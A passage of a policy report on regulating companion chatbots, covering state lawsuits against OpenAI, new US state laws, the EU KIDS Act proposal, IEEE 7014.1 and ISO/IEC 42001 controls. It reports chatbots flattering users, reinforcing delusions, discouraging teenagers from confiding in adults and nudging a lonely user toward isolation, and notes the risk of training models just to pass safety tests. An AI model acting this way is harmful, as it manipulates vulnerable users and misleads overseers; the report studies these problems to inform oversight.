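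Arizona makes an especially clear allegation of relational harm. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the state's claim that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. That discouragement could isolate a teenager even if the data never left OpenAI, but a privacy officer might see only the sharing of personal information as a problem.

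The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, arguing that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks. Nebraska also uses its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). A law about the design of services for children seems better suited to addressing compulsive use than a ban on misleading claims, though it would not help adults.

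The states want courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, strengthen its protections, and pay penalties and damages. Some also want limits on developing self-improving models, which has little to do with companionship.

OpenAI points to parental controls, break reminders and safeguards that reduce teenagers' exposure to material such as self-harm and explicit sexual content. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are evidence against most teenagers being dependent on ChatGPT, but they are little help in detecting a small group of heavy users. If 2% of teenagers used it for four hours a day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would still be 14.6 minutes.

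### Legal bases and relational harm

| Action | Conduct complained of | Legal basis | Remedy | Dependency or manipulation as a ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Luka | No legal basis for using data, poor privacy policy, no age checks | Data protection | €5 million fine and an order to comply | No |
| Advocacy groups' FTC complaint about Replika | Deceptive marketing, design that encourages dependence | Consumer protection | Action by the FTC, if it chooses | Yes, alleged |
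| FTC orders to seven companies | None alleged, questions about effects on young people | Power to conduct studies | Answers to the FTC | Covered by the questions |
| eSafety notices to four companies | None alleged, questions about explicit and self-harm material | Online safety | Answers, with fines for failing to reply | Only indirectly |
| Kentucky against Character Technologies | Leading children to self-harm, human-like design | Consumer protection | Changes to the app and penalties | Partly, alleged |
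| Florida against OpenAI | Unsafe design, compulsive use, feigned emotion, collection of children's data | Unfair and deceptive practices, product liability, negligence, nuisance | Injunctions, penalties and damages | Yes, alleged |
| Eight states against OpenAI | Excessive agreement, reinforced delusions, misleading safety claims | Consumer protection, plus a children's design law in Nebraska | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages | Partly, mainly through deception |

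Italy's action is the only one in the table that has led to findings and a fine, and dependency was not among its grounds. The actions that challenge the relationship between user and chatbot are still at the allegation stage. This is partly because data protection cases against chatbots began earlier. It is also easier to prove that a company had no age check than that its product made someone dependent.

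A state can get a company to change its product without proving in court that the product makes users dependent. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Levy reports that the company agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. A similar settlement could change how ChatGPT or a companion app treats its users, but it would bind only the company that signed it and might leave the legal meaning of dependency undecided.

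A company that assessed a companion chatbot under ISO/IEC 42001 in late 2026 without considering age checks, misleading safety claims or sycophancy would be ignoring problems that regulators have publicly complained about. These cases provide much less guidance on an adult who uses the app lawfully, understands that it is software and cannot stop using it.

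## Laws and standards written for companion chatbots

Most of those cases rest on laws written for other products, but since 2025 legislators have also written laws for companion chatbots. Twelve US states had passed one by September 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states in 2026. The European Commission has proposed rules on emotional dependency, and the engineering association IEEE has published recommendations for AI companions.

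### The twelve state laws

The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, identify four duties that recur across these laws.

| Duty | States, as of 1 September 2026 | A demanding version |
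|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI system | All 12 | Washington: the provider must stop the chatbot from claiming to be human to any user |
| Keep a crisis protocol | All 12 | Oregon: further intervention if a user still expresses suicidal thoughts after a referral |
| Give minors extra protection | All except New York and Rhode Island | Connecticut: no companion for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
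| Prevent the chatbot from posing as a mental health professional | Several | Colorado: also covers other professions, including dietitians and attorneys |

Most of the laws define a companion chatbot by what it can do, rather than by how its maker advertises it or how people use it. They cover systems that have human-like features and can sustain a relationship across conversations. Five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) also cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, whether or not a relationship develops.

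Small differences in wording can decide whether a law covers ChatGPT. Fraser and colleagues compare California's first law, which exempts systems "used only for" purposes such as productivity, with New York's 2025 law, which exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes. The California exemption clearly does not apply to ChatGPT, but it is uncertain whether the New York exemption does.

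The disclosure duty probably does the least to reduce relational harm, since users typically know that the chatbot is software. Fraser and colleagues still think it worthwhile because it imposes little burden and may help some people. New York's 2025 law requires a reminder at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, for adults as well as children. Owen, who talked to Iris for three hours a night, might have seen the second reminder only at the end of their conversation.

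Oregon's crisis rule is more promising because it addresses the problem of repeated referrals in Adam Raine's case. Providers must use clinical best practice to decide what the chatbot does when a referral has not worked. Colorado and Georgia also require escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis.

Bans on posing as a clinician are easy to enforce, since a transcript shows whether the chatbot claimed a licence. At least eight other state laws deal only with chatbots that offer mental health support. But these bans may do little about a companion chatbot that never claims to be a therapist, even if its user talks to it about their depression every evening.

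### California's first law, SB 243

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Operators must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

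From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This figure could easily mislead, because each of Raine's repeated referrals would have counted separately, with no sign that they all went to one boy. The law does require "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a requirement that Tobey and colleagues attribute only to Hawaii.

SB 243 barely touches dependency. Its only measure against long use is the break reminder, which is for minors.

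### Adam's Law

California went much further in its second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law requires an operator either to determine every user's age or to give all users the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Most other states protect minors only when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

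For apps, the operator will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. On the web, it will have to meet a standard that California's attorney general is still writing. The draft accepts facial age estimation and government identification but not a user's own statement of age.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the law in full. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must:

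- assess the risks to children before releasing or substantially modifying a chatbot, and reduce the risks it finds
- switch off memory and push notifications by default, and limit use to an hour per session and two hours a day, with only a parent able to change these settings
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging emotional reliance, discouraging breaks, flattering excessively or expressing romantic interest
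- notify a linked parent, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line, when a threat of suicide is credible and imminent
- let third parties report incidents.

Several of these duties deal directly with dependency and manipulation. The law also covers chatbots that ask users to buy things to keep the relationship going, or that discourage children from confiding in an adult.

The risk assessment is narrower, covering psychological harm only if it is severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". An operator could therefore argue that it excludes mild dependency or harm to an unusually fragile teenager. Operators must reassess the risks when an update "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and a company with the same expectation might decide that the update didn't require a new assessment.

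An operator must have its chatbot independently audited by 1 January 2029, or before release if that is later, and every two years after that. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, and the report must document how the operator tested its safeguards. Regulators would learn more about the product from this report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The recent winning bid for Character.AI's brand, apps and models was just over $32 million, so the exemption will probably cover most makers of dedicated companions.

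Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties for minors on 1 January 2027, but most of its own duties begin six months later. During those months, California operators would apparently not have to remind children to take breaks.

### Connecticut's "capable of" test and Colorado's draft rules

According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's law bars providers from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The law does not rely mainly on reasonable measures. Its list of harmful interactions is longer than those in the other state laws and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

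The difference matters because a language model can produce almost any reply on rare occasions. If a chatbot sent children a million replies a day and one in 100,000 discouraged a child from seeking help, that would happen ten times a day. Under a reasonable-measures test, the company could defend itself by showing that it had trained, tested and monitored the model well. Under Connecticut's test, those ten replies suggest that the chatbot is capable of the harm, and the company's own test results could show that the harm was foreseeable.

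Courts may read "capable" less literally, since otherwise few language models could pass. California's legislature passed a similar bill, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept children from companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of specified harms. Governor Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could unintentionally ban minors from using these products at all.

Colorado's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026. Colorado requires providers of any publicly available conversational AI service to estimate users' ages, and Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same techniques will satisfy both Colorado and California. That would help small companies, which might otherwise need a separate age check for each state.

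### New York's unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second companion law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Some concern content that most providers already prohibit, such as material that promotes suicide or is sexually explicit. Others are ordinary parts of a companion's manner:

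- suggesting that it is human or alive, or has human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user
- presenting personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal disclosures from an earlier session.

The law also covers encouraging users to keep secrets, isolate themselves or avoid professional help, and the attorney general can add features by regulation. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on that data.

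The law covers generative AI systems that hold an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. An operator may provide the listed features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. In New York, until Owen had proved that he was 41, the law would have barred Iris from telling him it would miss him or asking about his sister four days after he mentioned her.

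The founder of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, told Levy that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the forum's example of a chatbot that says it is proud of a child for confiding in it. The law does not make clear whether such a reply is harmless support or banned flattery.

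The law applies if a feature produces the behaviour "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa notes that the text does not expressly require a pattern, so one unexpected reply might be enough for a violation. This makes the rule easier to test than most limits on relationships, because an auditor needs only a transcript. But the rule would miss some of what happened to Owen. Iris's remark that a quiet night in sounded lovely might count as a personal opinion, but its answer that only Owen could decide about his sister's party probably would not, even though both made it easier for him to stay at home.

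### Europe's existing law and the KIDS Act

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found in May that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR may each cover part of the problem. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argued that these rules were insufficient and proposed additions to a planned Digital Fairness Act.

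Two parts of the AI Act matter most here. Article 50 requires providers to let people know they are dealing with an AI system. Article 5 bans manipulating people, or exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A lawyer could argue that a companion exploited Owen's situation after his divorce, but would have to show that this distorted his behaviour and caused significant harm. Teo and colleagues point out that there is little guidance on assessing harm that builds up gradually.

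On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would deal with this kind of harm directly, but only for children. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. It has four main parts:

1. Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
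2. By default, the chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier interactions, except where this is necessary for safety.
3. Providers must assess risks before release and continue to monitor them afterwards.
4. A social network, video platform or game may not switch on an embedded chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

The first part would require a company to look for dependency, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require. It would also cover a companion whose messages are each acceptable on their own. Roeingh's example is a chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, promises to always be there and encourages her to come back when she feels misunderstood.

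The word "likely" is hard to apply because a provider would have to predict, before release, which features turn attachment into dependency, and trials have not yet established a link between the two. A feature may also affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh adds that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, although training can make a chatbot agreeable without anyone designing a feature to do so.

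Under the proposal, micro and small enterprises would not have to monitor risks after release. Like California's audit exemption, this spares the companies least able to afford the work. But some companion apps come from small companies, and dependency is the harm that testing before release is least likely to reveal. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal, so its wording may change.

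### What a chatbot may remember

Adam's Law, S9051B and the KIDS Act all limit chatbot memory, with good reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that memory can make a chatbot more likely to agree with a user when it should not. But these limits may also prevent a chatbot from using what a child said the day before to recognize that she is in danger.

Consider Ruth, a fictional 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot on Monday night and returns after school on Tuesday.

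| What Ruth said on Monday | Possible use on Tuesday | New York | California, by default | EU proposal, by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is allergic to peanuts | A warning about a snack | Apparently barred | Allowed for her safety | Allowed for her safety |
| She had thought about suicide | Closer attention to a vague remark | Apparently barred | Allowed for her safety | Allowed for her safety |
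| She had quarrelled with her best friend | A question about the friend | Barred | Barred unless a parent turns memory on | Barred |
| Nobody else understands her | A count of how often she has said so | Unclear | Allowed if needed for her safety | Allowed if needed for her safety |

Brinsa takes the peanut example from the Future of Privacy Forum. New York's rule covers information about health, wellbeing or personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session, and it has no exception for safety. Brinsa notes that the law restricts using this information but not storing it, and does not define a session. If each visit to the app counts as a new session, the twelve-hour limit matters only when a single session lasts longer than twelve hours.

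The chatbot could ask Ruth whether she has any allergies. It could not easily ask about her suicidal thoughts, because New York also treats unprompted questions about emotions as unsafe. Read literally, the law would keep the chatbot from remembering that she had been suicidal and from asking how she felt. New York's 2025 law would still require a crisis referral if she mentioned suicide again, but a teenager who had already received one referral might be less direct the second time.

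The last row of the table matters for dependency because Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring patterns, which a company cannot see if it treats every conversation as the first. S9051B concerns what happens during an interaction, so staff might be able to study old logs separately. The company would then have to work out how to help Ruth without letting the chatbot use what the staff had found.

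Safety exceptions solve part of this problem, but a company could argue that almost anything a teenager confides is relevant to safety, including the quarrel, since losing a friend can make a teenager more isolated. One way to narrow the exception would be to let the software that checks for danger, but not the persona, read past conversations. Adam's Law seems to allow this, because its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe. For users aged 16 and 17, it also appears to allow memory by default if the operator has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to high-risk topics or limits on the length of conversations.

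It is uncertain how much limiting a chatbot's memory would protect children. Memory made little difference to most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though the participants were adults and their conversations were short. Sycophancy and privacy are therefore stronger reasons to limit memory than dependency is. On the present evidence, New York's version reduces safety more than necessary.

### China, Australia and the United Kingdom

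China has been more willing to regulate adults' use of companions. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive AI. They would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when someone showed signs of addiction, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also have forbidden providers to design products with the goal of replacing users' social contact. Rules like these would have applied to Owen throughout his month with Iris, but they would also have required the company to monitor his emotional state, which many users would find intrusive.

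In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner enforces an industry-drafted code that covers chatbots along with a wide range of other internet services. According to Fraser and colleagues, a provider must assess the risk that its system will generate restricted material, such as pornography or content about self-harm. The provider must check users' ages if the risk is high, and can choose between age checks and other safeguards if it is medium. The code also covers platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub that distribute AI models, and penalties can reach A$49.9 million.

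The Australian code mostly regulates content, so a companion that never produced restricted material could encourage dependency without breaching the code. But it requires suitably qualified staff to carry out the risk assessment and lets the regulator issue further guidance. Fraser and colleagues suggest using that guidance to add measures on harmful relationships.

The UK government announced in June 2026 that it would bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT, and use it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. If he is right, the ban would miss most of the use it is meant to control.

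### IEEE's recommended practice on emulated empathy

McStay also chaired the working group behind IEEE 7014.1, a document on the ethics of AI that simulates empathy. IEEE's standards board approved it on 12 February 2026, and IEEE (2026) published the 55-page text on 12 June. It covers general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants, co-pilots or similar partners.

*The first ethical standard for AI companions*, from the Emotional AI Lab, summarises 29 recommendations that about 70 experts drafted over 18 months. They cover a product's life from first concept to decommissioning. Their subjects include emotional dependency, manipulation, sycophancy, sexual interaction, crises, children and chatbots that imitate dead people. Under the recommendations, developers should be open about the machine's nature, avoid exploiting emotion and "design for wellbeing, not time-on-app".

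This is close to a list of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out, and it would give a conscientious company a much better starting point for an impact assessment. For example, a product team planning to retire a persona would find grief and unhealthy relationships in the same document as privacy and bias. The lab, which McStay directs, supported the standard's development and also presents it as something companies can audit against and courts can cite.

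An auditor might find it difficult to judge whether a company complies with an IEEE recommended practice. IEEE uses that term for advice worded with "should", so a company can follow most of it and explain why it departed from the rest. A recommendation not to exploit emotion also doesn't specify how often a chatbot can respond possessively to a user's goodbye before that counts as exploitation. A regulator could make the document more effective by requiring companies to say which recommendations they follow and to give evidence for each.

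### The argument for a duty of care

Fraser and colleagues divide the new rules into three groups and argue that good regulation needs all of them. "Locks and blocks" keep some users out and stop some content. Relational measures deal with unhealthy patterns between a user and a chatbot. Accountability measures, such as reports and complaint channels, let outsiders check what the company does.

The researchers compared Australia's code, New York's first law, California's SB 243 and OpenAI's own policies, and found that none combined the three well. Australia had the strongest accountability but few relational measures. OpenAI had the most developed relational measures, including moving users in severe distress to a less emotive model, but nobody outside the company could enforce them. One of the three researchers holds an honorary advisory position with Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which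 could have influenced their praise for the code.

Their study predates Adam's Law, which does combine age checks, limits on the relationship and independent audits, though only for children. Their main proposal, which would also cover adults, is a general duty of care requiring companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They argue that the law often imposes extra duties on people who profit from others' reliance on them, and that companion companies deliberately profit from such reliance.

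Unlike a list of unsafe features, a duty of care could cover Iris's habit of making it easier to stay at home, and harms that nobody has thought of yet. Companies would object that they could not know in advance what it required. Fraser and colleagues accept that the pressure for certainty is strong, and say it led the UK to turn a planned duty of care for online platforms into fairly specific rules. They would keep specific rules for known risks, but following them would not be enough to prove that a company had met the broader duty.

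Like ISO/IEC 42001, the proposal imposes an open-ended duty and leaves the details to judgement. The standard lets the company decide how much dependency is acceptable, but under a duty of care, a court or regulator could decide that the company had accepted too much. That gives the company a reason to look for harm, though the court or regulator would still need evidence about what a careful company would have noticed and done. Without an agreed measure of dependency, early decisions could be inconsistent.

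### The case for narrower rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, takes nearly the opposite view. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are copying measures that failed on social media. She opposes age checks for all users, blanket bans and time limits, and rejects the "addiction" narrative. She would have parents mark a child's device with a "child flag" that apps can read, and she supports better parental controls, more research and targeted rules on conversations about suicide.

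Her point about age checks is serious. Many people confide in a chatbot because nobody will know, and requiring a face scan or identity document undermines that. New York's law reduces the problem by requiring at least one method that preserves anonymity or does not need government identification. California's age signal works much like Ambrose's child flag, except that the flag would be optional, while California requires the operating system to ask for an age when someone sets up an account. An optional flag protects privacy better but does not protect a child whose parents never set it.

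Her case is weaker on sycophancy, which she advises legislators not to "scapegoat", because Cheng and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that flattery itself does harm. Her case is stronger on time limits, since two hours of homework help is different from two hours of confiding in a chatbot. Judging by OpenAI's figures for average use, California's two-hour default would affect few teenagers, but those few might include the most dependent.

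Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, told Brinsa's sources that S9051B's vague wording raises First Amendment concerns and could force companies to restrict tutoring and coding tools. A rule against personal opinions or flattery depends on a reply's content, so it looks more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a rule about push notifications. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in the Setzer case between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it. Laws may be more likely to survive a challenge if legislators regulate settings and features first, and wording only where the harm is clear.

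Business groups also object to the pace of legislation. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State argued that the state should test its 2025 law before adding a broader one, and that minors would lose access to educational tools. But the industry does not oppose all legislation. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 1119 built on the framework of a ballot initiative that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had halted.

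The objection most closely related to relational harm is that strict rules could hurt lonely users. Some of them find short-term relief in a companion chatbot, and would lose it if a law made the chatbot cold or closed it overnight. Fraser and colleagues, who favour regulation, note the same concern about Australia's social media age limit, which critics say falls hardest on marginalised young people. They think the problem is smaller for chatbots because children could still use safer versions, but they want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with notice. S9051B takes effect only two months after Hochul signed it, which leaves little time to prepare teenagers whose companions will stop remembering them.

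### Duties that the general standards lack

Some of the new duties correspond to parts of ISO/IEC 42001, and others have no equivalent there or in NIST's framework.

| Duty in the new laws and proposals | Closest match in the general standards | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | Impact assessment | Named harms, including severe psychological harm to children |
| Let third parties report harm | Control on reporting adverse impacts | Very little |
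| Tell users that the chatbot is AI | Controls on information for users | Set times and repeated reminders |
| Keep a crisis protocol | General incident response | A specific response to a suicidal user |
| Commission an independent audit | Voluntary certification | A legal duty and evidence that safeguards were tested |
| Check users' ages | Guidance on considering children | A duty to find out who is a child |
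| Limit reuse of past conversations | Privacy controls on purpose and consent | A limit that a child's own consent cannot lift |
| Limit session length and notifications | None | Defaults that only a parent can change |
| Avoid encouraging reliance, secrecy or isolation | None | A limit on how the chatbot treats the user |
| Avoid flattery and claims to have feelings | None that sets a limit | A limit on the chatbot's manner |
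| Prevent the chatbot from posing as a clinician | None | A prohibition |

The legal duties with no counterpart in the standard mostly concern how the product behaves, which a management system standard leaves to the company. They show that legislators can write such limits, even if some of the wording is too broad. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would have to take account of the laws that apply to it, so these duties could enter its management system. It would then have detailed controls for a 15-year-old in New York or California, but its controls on dependency among adults would still be based mainly on its own risk criteria.

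## Controls that could close the gaps

A company can control how its chatbot treats adults without waiting for a new law or a revised standard. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to identify any controls it needs beyond those in Annex A, and a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text lets it design these controls or take them from existing sources. Once the company lists a control in its statement of applicability, an auditor can check whether staff carry it out.

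Eight such controls would between them address all five relational harms.

| Control | Main harm addressed | Where it attaches in ISO/IEC 42001 | What an auditor would inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational impact assessment with a clinician | All five, especially dependency | 6.1.4, A.4.6, A.5.2, A.5.4 | The clinician's notes, and design changes that followed |
| Limits on engagement targets | Dependency | 6.2, A.6.1.2 | Staff targets, bonus terms and the measures that decide between versions |
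| Rules for personas and farewells | Manipulation | A.6.2.2, A.6.2.3 | System prompts, and replies to several hundred test goodbyes |
| Long-conversation tests before release | Delusion reinforcement, mishandled crisis | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5 | Pass marks, the date someone set them, results and waivers |
| Monitoring across sessions | Dependency, delusion reinforcement | 9.1, A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8 | Error rates, and what staff did about a sample of alerts |
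| Crisis protocol with human escalation | Mishandled crisis | A.6.2.6, A.9.3 | Response times, night staffing and cases in which a referral failed |
| Incident category for relational harm | Dependency, delusion reinforcement | 10.2, A.8.3 to A.8.5 | The incident log, relatives' reports and the causes staff found |
| Plan for changing or ending a persona | Distress at change or withdrawal | 8.1, A.6.2.7, A.8.2 | Notice given, support offered and complaints afterwards |

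The standard's definition of a control includes a note that a control may not have the effect the company intended. This is a real possibility for most of these eight controls.

### An impact assessment with a clinician

ISO/IEC 42001 already requires an impact assessment, so this control mostly specifies what it should cover. The company lists the five relational harms, names a clinician to take part, and decides what will prompt a new assessment. The standard's guidance suggests reassessing after a significant change in a system's purpose or in the sensitivity of its data. A companion chatbot company could add other triggers, such as a new memory feature, a new voice, or a change in how it trains the model on users' ratings.

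The guidance also suggests recording both positive and negative effects. A clinician who looks only for harm may treat ordinary attachment as an illness, and Fraser and colleagues warn against pathologising users.

A clinician employed by the company may also hesitate to delay a profitable feature. The guidance for Control A.3.3 offers some protection by recommending a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously and without reprisals. An auditor could ask the company to name a feature that changed because of an assessment. If it can't name one after two years, the assessments probably aren't affecting its product decisions.

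The evidence for this control is indirect. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress by writing ideal answers and rating the model's attempts. Undesired replies then became less common, but OpenAI also changed several other things, so nobody can say how much the clinicians contributed. The clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of ratings. If half the replies were good, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. A company should therefore consult more than one clinician on a hard case.

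### Engagement targets

Clause 6.2 requires a company to set objectives for its AI, make them measurable where practicable, and decide who is responsible for them. In the guidance's example, a company that adopts fairness as an objective should carry it through to the specification, training and tests. A company that makes companion chatbots could do the same with users' independence. No team's bonus would depend on minutes of use or the number of users who return each day, and a clinician would review any new feature that increased hours of use among the most frequent tenth of users.

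A limit on targets restricts the staff and, unlike a time limit, still lets users talk all evening if they want to.

No trial described so far shows what happens when a company changes what it rewards its staff for.

Dropping time spent as a goal would likely have two side effects. The company may lose revenue, which matters to a small firm that relies on subscriptions. It may also stop measuring time spent, and so lose one of its few signs of user dependency. It should keep the measurement and treat a sharp rise as a warning.

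### Personas and farewells

A simple farewell rule would require the chatbot to answer a goodbye with a goodbye, without pleading, asking a question or hinting at something more to come. A persona rule is harder to write because it has to cover cases like Owen's, in which Iris never asked him to stay at home. One version would tell the chatbot to show interest in a user's plans with other people and never give reasons to cancel them.

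OpenAI has adopted a general rule of this kind. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role play with users under 18 or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

An example OpenAI published in 2025 shows how hard such rules are to apply. A user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot replies that it is there to add to the good things people give, and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks what makes these conversations easier than talking to people. The question might help the user reflect, but it also keeps the conversation going.

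The goodbye experiments support a ban on manipulative farewells, but no one knows whether it would reduce dependency. A ban may make a companion seem cold to someone who enjoys an affectionate goodbye, or spoil a story in which a character has reason to beg.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Reminders that users are talking to a chatbot may not work as a company's main protection against attachment, although many of the new state laws require them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague. They argue that people who seek out a chatbot for conversation already know what it is, so they learn nothing new from a reminder, and that a reminder could worsen distress in someone who is already isolated.

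The paper by Laestadius and her colleague is an opinion paper, not a trial. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery give some support to its claim that reminders fail. Its claim that reminders hurt is plausible but has less support. Laestadius and her colleague still think some reminders may help if companies word and time them carefully.

A company can control the timing of notices that tell users they are talking to software, even where the law fixes the interval between them. If a user has just written that nobody would miss her, the next message should not be one of these notices. An auditor could search crisis transcripts for that sequence.

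### What OpenAI measured after changing its model

The most detailed published results on changing a chatbot's manner come from a GPT-5 update, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October 2025. OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Subject of the conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use, against GPT-5 of August 2025 | Fall in clinicians' ratings of hard cases, against GPT-4o | Compliant replies in automated tests, before and after |
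|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three measures improved for every subject, so the result is probably not an accident of one test. But the clinicians found much less improvement than the other measures showed. On emotional reliance, the new model still gave 58 undesired replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. Part of the difference may come from the comparison with an older model and the choice of hard cases.

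The figures for real use are also relative. A fall from 5% of replies to 1% is an 80% reduction, and so is a fall from 0.5% to 0.1%. OpenAI defined what counts as an undesired reply and counted them itself. An outside auditor would want the underlying rates and a sample of the replies.

These results are good evidence that a company can train a chatbot to respond better to an attached user. They don't show that users became less attached, since OpenAI measured only the chatbot's replies.

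### Long conversations as a condition of release

A long-conversation test is a control only if a bad result can stop a release. The company sets a pass mark beforehand, names the person who can block the release, and records the reason for any exception.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows why both the test and the pass mark matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and the model it was replacing. In the older, standard tests, a grader checks only the final reply in a fixed conversation. In the newer ones, an AI plays a user who responds to the chatbot, and the grader checks every chatbot reply.

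| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, standard | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Mental health, simulated users | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18 | 93.7% | 92.1% |

A company that relied on the standard self-harm test would have seen almost no difference between the models. With simulated users, however, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, the only statistically significant worsening in the table.

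OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. The decision is defensible because the simulated conversations are deliberately hard and don't represent ordinary use. But experiments with real users can easily miss a change in rare behaviour. An auditor would ask whether OpenAI had set a pass mark before it saw the scores, and who decided that 90.1% was good enough.

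A score per reply can also make a long conversation look safer than it is. At 96.1% per reply, the chance of at least one violation in 20 replies would be

1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 55%

if each reply were independent of the others. At 98.9% it would be about 20%. Violations probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true figures may be lower, but an auditor should ask for the share of conversations with a violation as well as the share of replies.

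Results can change again within weeks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among under-18s and on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. A yearly test would have missed both the fall and the recovery.

Testing adds delay and cost, and the company may be tempted to train the model specifically to pass. A model can also pass by becoming too cautious, so the company needs a matching set of harmless conversations in which the chatbot should stay warm and helpful.

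### Monitoring across sessions

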